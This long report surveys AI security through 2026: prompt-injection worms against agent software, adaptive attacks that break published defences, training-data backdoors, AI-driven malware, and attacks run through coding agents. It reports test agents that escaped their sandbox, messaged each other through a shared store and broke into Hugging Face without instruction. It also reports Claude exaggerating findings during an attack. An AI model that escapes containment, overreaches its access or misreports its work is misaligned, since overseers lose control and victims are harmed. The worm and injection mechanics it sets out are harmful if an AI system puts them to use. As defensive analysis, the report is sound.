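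In Anthropic's tests of coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5, an automated attacker that adapted its injections succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, Narisetty and colleagues report. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and the attacker's adaptation did not overcome that. Still, a defence that fails 63% of the time against an attacker who can make a hundred attempts is too weak to protect a bank account.

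Attackers with many targets don't need to succeed against any particular one. If they send a prompt injection to a million assistants and it has a 1% chance of working on each, they will control 10,000 on average. That average is the same even if the outcomes are correlated, but the actual number can then vary much more. When all the assistants run the same model, one message might work on nearly all of them or on none.

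Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition, which the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. An attack usually counted as a success only if it triggered the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

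The participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker usually has to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

### Worms made of text

A prompt injection becomes a worm if the attacker's text also gets the agent to pass that text on. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes an early demonstration from 2024, Morris II, which targeted e-mail assistants that look up old messages when they write new ones. The assistant retrieved a hostile message, followed its instructions, and copied it into outgoing mail. The worm did not persist in the assistant, and it stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved that message.

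In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) stored their worm somewhere more permanent. They attacked OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers to run an agent continuously. OpenClaw has more than 40,000 active installations and connects to messaging services, where agents exchange messages with people and other agents. At the start of every session, it loads a few settings files into the model's instructions and treats them as the owner's wishes.

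The worm first gets an agent to write the attacker's instructions into one of those files (persistence). When the agent next starts, it reads the file and carries out the attacker's command, such as collecting information about the computer (execution). The instructions also include a command to send them to other agents in the shared channels (spread). The worm does not exploit a programming error at any stage.

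The March 2026 project page, *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses the worm's earlier name and reports that the whole chain succeeded in 64.5% of 1,800 trials on four models. The current version of the paper adds a fifth model, Nemotron-3-Super, and reports a 63% success rate over 2,250 trials. In both versions, success rates for individual models range from 40% to 84%.

The worm had up to three attempts in each trial. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the rate expected if the three attempts were independent.

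| Model | Persistence | Execution | Spread | Whole chain | Whole chain, first attempt | Three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% | 53% |

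Retrying raised the worm's success rate against every model, but always by less than it would have if the attempts were independent. Against GLM-5, the rate rose only from 48% to 56%, which suggests that the model usually refused again after refusing an attack the first time.

Kimi-K2.5 passed the worm on more often than it ran the harmful command. Some of its agents therefore spread the worm without doing visible damage themselves, and a defender who looked only for harmful commands would have missed them.

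The worm also succeeded more often when it arrived as an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace (82% of trials) than as a direct message (55%) or a web link (51%). It spread further through add-ons and links than through direct messages, because each agent passed on the same file or address. In direct messages, each model had to write the instructions out again, and they became vaguer as they spread. Direct-message chains averaged 3.0 steps out of a possible five, compared with 4.8 for add-ons.

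Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tried to overcome that limit. They used one model to propose worm texts, another to summarise and paraphrase them as an agent might, and a third to judge whether the instructions had survived. They then attacked three agent programs, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. The worm hid in files that the agents reread on a schedule, so it needed no human action after the first message. It spread through chains of three agents on each program, and through one chain that crossed between programs.

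They provide less evidence than Zhang and colleagues do. They tested two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and report that both complied every time. But they give most other results only as a tick or as "high" and "lower", and leave detailed measurements for later. The study is more useful for showing that a text worm can move between different programs than for any success rate.

To keep spreading, a text worm also needs each infected agent to infect more than one other, on average, before somebody cleans it up. At a 40% success rate, each must reach more than 2.5 vulnerable agents, and at 84%, more than about 1.2. Zhang and colleagues project that the worm would reach most of OpenClaw's 40,000 installations, assuming that each agent meets five others in every round of interaction and that all the agents use default settings. They accept that the worm would spread more slowly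 in practice, because people would notice some of the strange requests and real channels are busier than their test.

They also tested defences on four of the models. Written rules in the agent's settings, such as never to change those settings at a stranger's request, cut the success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Blocking the agent from running commands stopped the harmful command but left persistence and spread almost unchanged. A sandbox, a sealed environment that discards the agent's changes when a session ends, reduced all three to zero because the worm could not write itself into the real file. Presumably the agent would also lose useful changes to its settings.

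OpenClaw already includes this sandbox, but none of the 82 usable settings files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub had it switched on. Most of those files were templates or backups, and people who publish their settings may not be typical, so the true share of users who have it on could be above zero, though it is unlikely to be high.

### Training and filters against attackers who adapt

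Most early defences tried to make the model ignore injected instructions or catch them before the model read them. Developers trained models on examples of attacks, repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, or filtered that text. Many of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests, which generally used a fixed list of known attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. An adaptive attacker tries an injection, observes how the defended system reacts, keeps what came closest to working and tries again. The researchers used both automated methods and more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed more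 than 90% of the time, although most had failure rates near zero in their original evaluations. For example, when the defence was to repeat the user's request, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much breaking it would cost. A defence that makes attacks more expensive can still be worth having against criminals, who care about cost. Even so, buyers could learn very little from the original near-zero figures about what a determined attacker could do.

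Later work has found smaller gaps, but they are not reassuring. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, in tests on a small model, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well against fixed attacks. *MINE* (2026) presents a new filter and tests it against an attack its developers designed to get past it. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones. Outsiders might well do better, since they could exploit weaknesses the developers hadn't thought of.

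A weak attacker can also make a defence look strong. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method, reports testing its models with an adaptive attack program. In most cases the program never succeeded even once, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper therefore does not count the result as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed injections.

The most recent large test suggests that robustness depends heavily on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind used 16 AI agents as attackers. The agents worked in teams, shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. They had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and an attempt counted only if the target made exactly the intended tool call. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the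 target resisted every attempt.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

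Gemini 4 Argon looks completely secure against the weaker attacker, but it failed in a third of the scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself and had enough tries. The newest Gemini model is far more robust than its predecessors, so training helps, but the same progress produces better attackers. The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table had almost no resistance, even though they do well on tests of general ability.

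The attackers improved further when they could learn from one scenario to the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Gemini 4 Argon's attacks in 35% of scenarios when Argon started with no prepared strategies, but in only 5% when Argon could add each successful method to a shared collection and use it later. This is another way that independence can fail, and here it helps the attacker.

The experiment probably overstates the danger of serious harm. The attackers only had to trigger harmless actions, such as recording a health measurement when the user had asked to book a tutor, and a model might do that but refuse to transfer money. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can combine steps that each look harmless to cause harm. They had also switched off the protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models. In a separate test with those protections on and with malicious goals, attackers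 using GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with up to 25 tries at each. The success rate was much lower, but the attacker was also weaker and had fewer tries.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

A designer can limit what an attack can do when the model fails to resist it. CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. That model receives only the user's request and writes a short program, such as one that fetches new messages, picks out the urgent ones and shows a summary. Ordinary software then runs the program. A separate model without tools reads the messages and returns only the values the program needs. The software also tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this before calling a tool.

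The hostile marketing e-mail can no longer get another message marked as read, because the program has no such step. But if the model without tools reads all the messages together, the attacker's text could still cause it to leave the deadline out of the summary. CaMeL protects the agent's actions much more than it protects the accuracy of what the agent tells the user.

CaMeL also makes some tasks harder. It prevents the content of an e-mail from determining the agent's actions, which is what a user wants when they say "do whatever my boss asks in this e-mail". On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens, according to figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues.

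More recent tests found higher overhead. *CapLite* (2026), which compares defences on agents built from small models, reports that CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 93,700 tokens per task, against 28,000 with no defence. Agents with CaMeL completed about 29% of their tasks while under attack. Agents with Progent, a looser design that checks each tool call against a set of rules, completed 40.6%, but Progent let through 676 attacks. *CapLite*'s own design stopped every attack, used 17,100 tokens per task and was about as useful as CaMeL, though its developers ran the comparison.

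On a set of newly written attacks, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that CaMeL cut the success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. A filter called PromptArmor allowed 7.5% of attacks to succeed and completed 90% of tasks. All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 attacks, so the difference in security may be only three successful attacks versus one. The attacks did not adapt to the defences, and adaptive attacks have broken filters before, so the filter may be less secure than this test indicates, even though most people would choose it on these numbers.

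Some of CaMeL's loss in usefulness comes from poor tool documentation. The model has to write a program to handle a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs to know the output's format, which many tools don't describe. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of agents, which became reasonably useful only after these descriptions were added. The paper describes this as a modest job that a company does once for each set of tools.

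It is less clear how well these designs withstand adaptive attackers. An attacker's text can't change a fixed rule, which is a good reason to expect them to do better than filters. But Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for them comes from fixed attacks, as it once did for filters. When they tested Progent with a small model, it reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind did no better, at 2.6%. They tried only one such attack, and they say the result is consistent with these designs being harder to beat but doesn't establish it. The rules also depend on correct labels. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system will treat it as the user's own.

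### Poisoned training data

CaMeL relies on the model that writes the program, but that model would be untrustworthy if somebody had tampered with its training. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could publish documents that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

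*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it, as researchers used to assume. That assumption implied that the largest models would be the hardest to poison. In a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

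Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack depended on the percentage of poisoned text, that model would have needed more than 5,000 documents to reach the share that was enough for the smallest model. Almost anyone could publish 250 web pages, although an attacker would still have to get them into the developer's training data.

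The result is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. The backdoor only produced gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic describes the findings as applying to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. An agent that quietly leaks files in response to a trigger would have to learn far more complicated behaviour, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough. The largest model in the experiment was also small by current standards.

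In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues did produce a harmful backdoor by poisoning the data for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. The models then complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present and mostly refused them otherwise. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, and getting that is harder than publishing text on the web.

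The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive later safety training. Earlier studies have produced conflicting results. In one of the researchers' own tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Defenders also have a timing advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model before releasing it.

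## AI-driven malware and attacks found in real networks

Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers, sees how people misuse Google's Gemini models, and draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations after a break-in. It published five reports on attackers' use of AI between November 2025 and November 2026, and its assessment did not change steadily in one direction.

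In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse" because it had found malware that queries a language model while running. But three months later, it reported that government-backed hackers had achieved no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat, and that it had seen no evidence of AI agents at work in real attacks. In May 2026, the group described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of models, along with a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. By September it was reporting agents that ran large parts of an attack, and in November it declared that attackers had crossed "a significant threshold".

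### Malware that queries a model

The malware in these reports is much less capable than the laboratory worms. The table sorts five examples by the four grades of adaptation. The descriptions and evidence of use come from Google, but the grades do not.

| Malware | What the model does | Evidence of use | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental | One |
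| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | Used against Ukraine | Two |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's machine for passwords and keys | Used in real attacks | At least two |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that fetches and starts a second program | Probably a proof of concept | Two |
| PROMPTSPY | Reads a phone's screen and chooses where to tap | No victims named | Three, for narrow tasks |

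PROMPTFLUX prompts Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. One variant was meant to do this every hour. In other samples the developer had disabled the function that installs the new version, and Google's analysts concluded that the malware could not yet compromise a device. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, as worms did long before language models. The analysts wrote that the developer wanted a script that could "evolve over time", but they describe no step that gives the model information about which versions antivirus software has caught. Without that information, there is no particular reason to expect later versions to evade detection better than earlier ones.

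PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian government-backed hacking group APT28 used in 2025, was the first malware Google saw querying a model in a live operation. The program poses as an image generator. While the victim uses it, it requests commands from a Qwen model and runs them. The requests are fixed, and Google doesn't describe any step where the results go back to the model so it can generate different commands, so the malware remains at grade two.

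An ordinary script could have contained the same commands. Leaving them out gives antivirus software less to recognise, but the malware then has to contact an AI service, which defenders can watch for. Although Qwen is an open-weight model, PROMPTSTEAL reached it through the model-hosting company Hugging Face, probably with stolen access keys, so Hugging Face could cut off its access. QUIETVAULT has less need of an outside account because it uses AI tools the victim has already installed.

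HONESTCUE is on the border between grades one and two. It requests new code from Gemini each time, which is grade two, but the code always does the same job, and the attacker gains mainly a changed appearance, as at grade one. It runs the code in memory without saving it as a file, which leaves less for a scanner to find. The group suspected a single author or a small team with limited skill, partly because one account had submitted all the samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware.

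PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor discovered by the security company ESET, comes closest to the laboratory agents. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and a goal. Gemini returns a tap or a swipe, the malware performs it, and the process repeats with the new screen. The first known use of this process was to pin the malicious app in the list of recent apps so that it keeps running. A fixed series of taps would often fail at this because menus differ from phone to phone. The operators can also supply other goals. This is grade-three behaviour, but it takes place on a phone that the malware has already infected. Google's analysts found no infected apps in the company's app store.

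Attackers also use models to write malware that runs without AI. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations, contain harmless filler code that a model apparently wrote to hide the harmful part. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Adding such filler is an easy way to disguise malware, but the malware does not adapt once it's released.

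### Attacks that people run through coding agents

It is often easier for an attacker to have an agent carry out the attack with ordinary hacking tools, from a computer the attacker controls, than to put a model inside the malware.

Anthropic has published two early cases, both involving its coding agent, Claude Code. In August 2025 it described a criminal it calls GTG-2002, who stole data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude looked for ways in, collected passwords, helped choose which data to take, and read the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand. Anthropic did not say what percentage of the work Claude did.

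In November 2025, Anthropic announced GTG-1002, a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. They told Claude that it was working for a security firm on legitimate tests, and they broke the attack into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decisions per campaign.

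That percentage measures the share of the hands-on steps, which differ greatly in importance. A conventional scanning program that checks 10,000 addresses also performs nearly all the steps in that part of an attack. People who choose the target, approve the break-in and decide what to steal may perform 10% of the steps and still direct the whole operation.

Outside experts also complained that Anthropic released no technical traces of the attack, so defenders elsewhere could not check whether the same hackers had targeted them. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont saw nothing new in the techniques. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much out of models that often frustrate other users. Anthropic also corrected its account of how fast the agent worked and acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and claimed to have passwords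 that did not work.

Later cases make Tentler's objection less persuasive. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* describes a break-in that Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker who had taken over an organisation's cloud account gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions. In less than six hours, they planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys belonging to other organisations. The AI managed the search for flaws, fixed its own errors and changed network addresses without help. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's cloud account.

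By autumn 2026, attackers were also using ready-made agent programs published for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack its own systems. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX, on 13 November. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy, among others. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* adds that Google confirmed the use of two more, CAIRN and PentAGI, against live targets. These programs find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics based on the results, which puts them at grade three. The general claim that agents can do most of the hands-on work no longer depends on GTG-1002, though these cases don't prove Anthropic's figure for it.

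### What exploit_agent did

In its September 2026 report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not yet seen attackers using "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild", according to Help Net Security. Ten weeks later, the group announced that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

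The evidence came from a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. It held a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several language models, some of them running locally. As Help Net Security and NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* describe it, the system performed four steps:

1. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch.
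2. It worked out from the differences which flaw the patch had removed.
3. It wrote an exploit for that flaw.
4. It ran the exploit without asking anyone.

All of these steps concern n-days, so a site that had installed the patch was safe from that exploit.

The server also held scripts for use after a break-in. They could explore the victim's network, guess passwords, install hidden programs for remote control, and remove similar programs left by rival hackers. Kumari writes that the system supported these activities, but none of the published accounts shows that the AI chose when to run the scripts or ran them by itself. A person may have taken over once the exploit worked.

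The server contained data stolen from victims, which is good evidence that the operator attacked real organisations. The operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Exploit_agent's contribution is less clear. NDTV points out that Google did not say how many organisations were affected, or establish that an exploit written by the system had led to any of the thefts. The operator could have stolen the data with exploits obtained elsewhere. The system was labelled a "pilot" in a comment in the configuration file, so the operator may have been testing it.

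Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the discovery as a fully automated attack. Coin Insider notes in *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* that Google distinguished the activity it had seen from an attack that is autonomous at every stage. This narrower description fits the evidence better.

It also makes the two Google reports easier to reconcile. SiliconANGLE notes that the September report covered the second quarter, so exploit_agent may have come into use afterwards. A system can also find and exploit flaws fully automatically without automating the whole attack. But the timing of the November announcement also depended on luck. If the operator had secured the server, Google might have had nothing to report then, even if the same attacks had taken place.

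### The speed of the PaperCut campaign

A less publicised campaign provides better evidence of harm. In August 2026, attackers began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers. Together, the flaws let an outsider run commands without logging in. GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic across the internet, studied one campaign that began four days after the flaws became public. According to NDTV, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to compromise at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software with a DeepSeek model.

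The attacker went from an empty workspace to control of a first victim in just under four hours. Once the wider campaign had started, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds. The attacker collected passwords or keys from 280 victims and more sensitive system secrets from 147.

The PaperCut campaign shows that an attacker with agents can exploit a new flaw at hundreds of organisations before they patch it, which Guan and colleagues did not test in real time. The campaign was not a worm, though, and human attackers have also exploited well-known flaws within days. The 26-second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because any program can send a finished exploit to many targets at once.

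The four hours matter more because they leave defenders less time. Suppose a company installs patches a week after release. If attackers take five days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for two days. If they take four hours, the same schedule leaves it exposed for almost seven days, more than three times as long.

Speed also makes attackers easier to detect. Google's analysts say in Help Net Security that these systems "trade stealth for velocity". The systems send a lot of unusual traffic and leave recognisable traces in code, which supports the trade-off that Anthropic's researchers expected for AI worms. Models also produce many exploits that do not work. Hundreds of these appeared online after two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, were patched in October 2026. They were of little use to attackers, but defenders still had to check each one.

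### AI software as a way in

Attackers have also begun to break in through the software that companies use to build and run AI. Most of these break-ins are supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker hides malicious code in a product that the victim trusts and installs.

In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several widely used software projects, including Trivy, which developers use to search for security flaws, and LiteLLM, which connects a company's programs to models from different providers. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the group added a program that steals passwords and keys from the machines developers use to build software. The group then made money from the stolen passwords and keys through ransomware and extortion gangs.

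LiteLLM is a particularly useful target because it sits between a company and all of its AI providers, so it may hold the access keys for each of them. Whoever steals the keys can run models at the company's expense without ever looking at its files. Mandiant dealt with several broadly similar thefts in 2026, and Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Underground shops resell access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

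TeamPCP's original method needed no AI, but the group later began attacking AI assistants. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, it used malware called DUSTMAKER, which hides instructions in the folders where coding assistants keep their settings. The assistant reads these instructions and runs the attacker's commands in the background. This is prompt injection by criminals, and it exploits the same weakness as the OpenClaw worm that Zhang and colleagues built.

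MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean group, targeted cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. According to Help Net Security, its members used AI-generated photographs to pose as recruiters, invited employees to fake online meetings, and persuaded them to run a "diagnostic" script. Once inside, they changed the Claude Code settings in the company's internal code repositories so that the assistant downloaded a backdoor whenever a developer started it there.

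As described, this attack used a settings file to make the software around the model fetch the backdoor. It did not have to deceive the model, so training a model to resist prompt injection would not help. A company could reduce the risk by requiring a second person to approve changes to such files, as many already do for program code, and by limiting what the assistant can download.

Real attackers have also used add-ons, the most effective route in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In February 2026, VirusTotal's researchers reported malicious packages disguised as skills for OpenClaw. OpenClaw now has VirusTotal scan every skill in its public marketplace and blocks those that look malicious. The scan examines what a package's code does, so it is probably less reliable when the harm comes from instructions to a model written in ordinary sentences.

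### What vendors can't see

Security companies report the attacks they are in a position to notice. PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY all send their requests to Gemini, which Google runs. Google can examine misuse of its own service but sees much less of what people do with Claude or ChatGPT, so this pattern doesn't mean criminals prefer Gemini. In February 2026, Google's analysts wrote that they had not yet seen AI agents at work in real attacks, although Anthropic had described such a campaign three months earlier. Both companies may have accurately reported what they saw.

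Outsiders see little of what attackers do with open-weight models on their own machines. Some attackers also run these models on other people's computers. IT-Administrator reports that a China-linked group broke into North American research institutions to steal AI research, and set up open-weight models in the institutions' cloud accounts so that commercial AI providers couldn't block it. Investigators generally discover such cases only when they examine a break-in for another reason.

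Careless attackers are also easier to find. The operator of exploit_agent left a server open. So did the operator of another system, where Google found more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Iranian hackers asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address and encryption key of their own control server, which helped Google disrupt their operation. Competent attackers make fewer of these mistakes, so the published cases probably understate what the best attackers can do.

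It is often unclear whether AI was involved in an attack at all. The zero-day exploit in the May 2026 report could bypass the second login step of a popular administration tool, though only for an attacker who already had a valid password. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google alerted the tool's developers and may have prevented the attack. Google's analysts had "high confidence" that a model had helped, because the code contained textbook explanations and an invented severity score. Those are good clues, especially the invented score, but they don't show how much of the work a human did. SiliconANGLE nevertheless calls this the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit, which is a stronger claim than Google's.

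Google recorded an average of eight zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the total doesn't separate exploits written with AI from the rest, and August may have been an outlier. None of the reports gives the share of all break-ins that succeeded because of AI, which would be the most useful figure for defenders.

Finally, the companies that publish these reports also sell protection. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes a product called AI Threat Defense alongside its warning. This is a reason to be more sceptical of phrases like "significant threshold" than of the specific findings. Google had little commercial reason to write in February that it had seen no breakthrough, or to disclose that malware was using Gemini. Some of the findings also have outside support. Ukraine's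 computer emergency team reported PROMPTSTEAL under another name, and the FBI issued its own warning about ARTEX.

### No confirmed AI worm

None of the cases that Google, Anthropic and GreyNoise had described by the end of November 2026 was a self-sustaining AI worm, one that keeps spreading without an operator.

PROMPTFLUX tries to copy itself but can't break in, and it relied on access to Gemini that Google has since shut off. Operators controlled the systems that do break in, including exploit_agent and the PaperCut agents, and nobody has reported that these systems copied themselves onto victims' machines. There is also little sign of grade four. One of the exposed servers held files for storing an agent's knowledge and memory, and a suspected Chinese group gave its agents a lasting record of a target's weak points. Such records could make later attacks more effective, but Google has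 not shown that they did.

Attackers already have several of the parts needed for an AI-driven worm. They run open-weight models on stolen computers, launch automated attacks from victims' cloud accounts, and exploit new flaws within hours. But they may not need a worm. Its main economic advantage is free computing, and stolen access to commercial AI is also cheap. Attackers who keep control of their attacks can also choose profitable victims and stop if the police start investigating. A worm becomes more attractive if AI providers get better at closing stolen accounts.

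The absence of a confirmed case is stronger evidence against some kinds of worm than others. A worm that spread quickly through company networks would be hard to miss, as WannaCry and NotPetya were in 2017, and its model traffic would make it even more conspicuous. Such a worm is unlikely to have infected thousands of companies unnoticed. A slow worm on unmonitored television boxes and home routers could go undetected for much longer.

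## Cases in which AI agents under test broke into outside systems

Somebody intended every attack described so far, even if it was only a researcher with a simulated network. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute then reported that agents in their tests had also targeted real organisations.

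### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to see what they could do without them. It relied on sealed environments to keep the agents off the internet.

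Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some of the flaws can't be exploited, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

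OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. However, they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some worked out how to leave notes for each other there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July. By OpenAI's count, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

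The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the store's software. Online, they found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. On 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

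The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over someone else's program on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

### Two companies investigating the same intruder

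Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort alerts. The company had locked the agents out by 13 July. Three days later it published a disclosure that described an autonomous attacker running on an unknown model. It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the roughly 17,000 logged actions with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack code. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that did best in Anthropic's copying test, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The agents faced no such filters, so in this case the filters hindered only the defenders.

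OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity inside its own network. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in that investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

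OpenAI had received several earlier warnings:

- On 8 May, an agent in training couldn't reach the files its task required, so it tried to break into the software store to get online.
- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded in getting online that way. An internal team saw some agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access at around that time.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
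- On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and they repaired the flaw involved.
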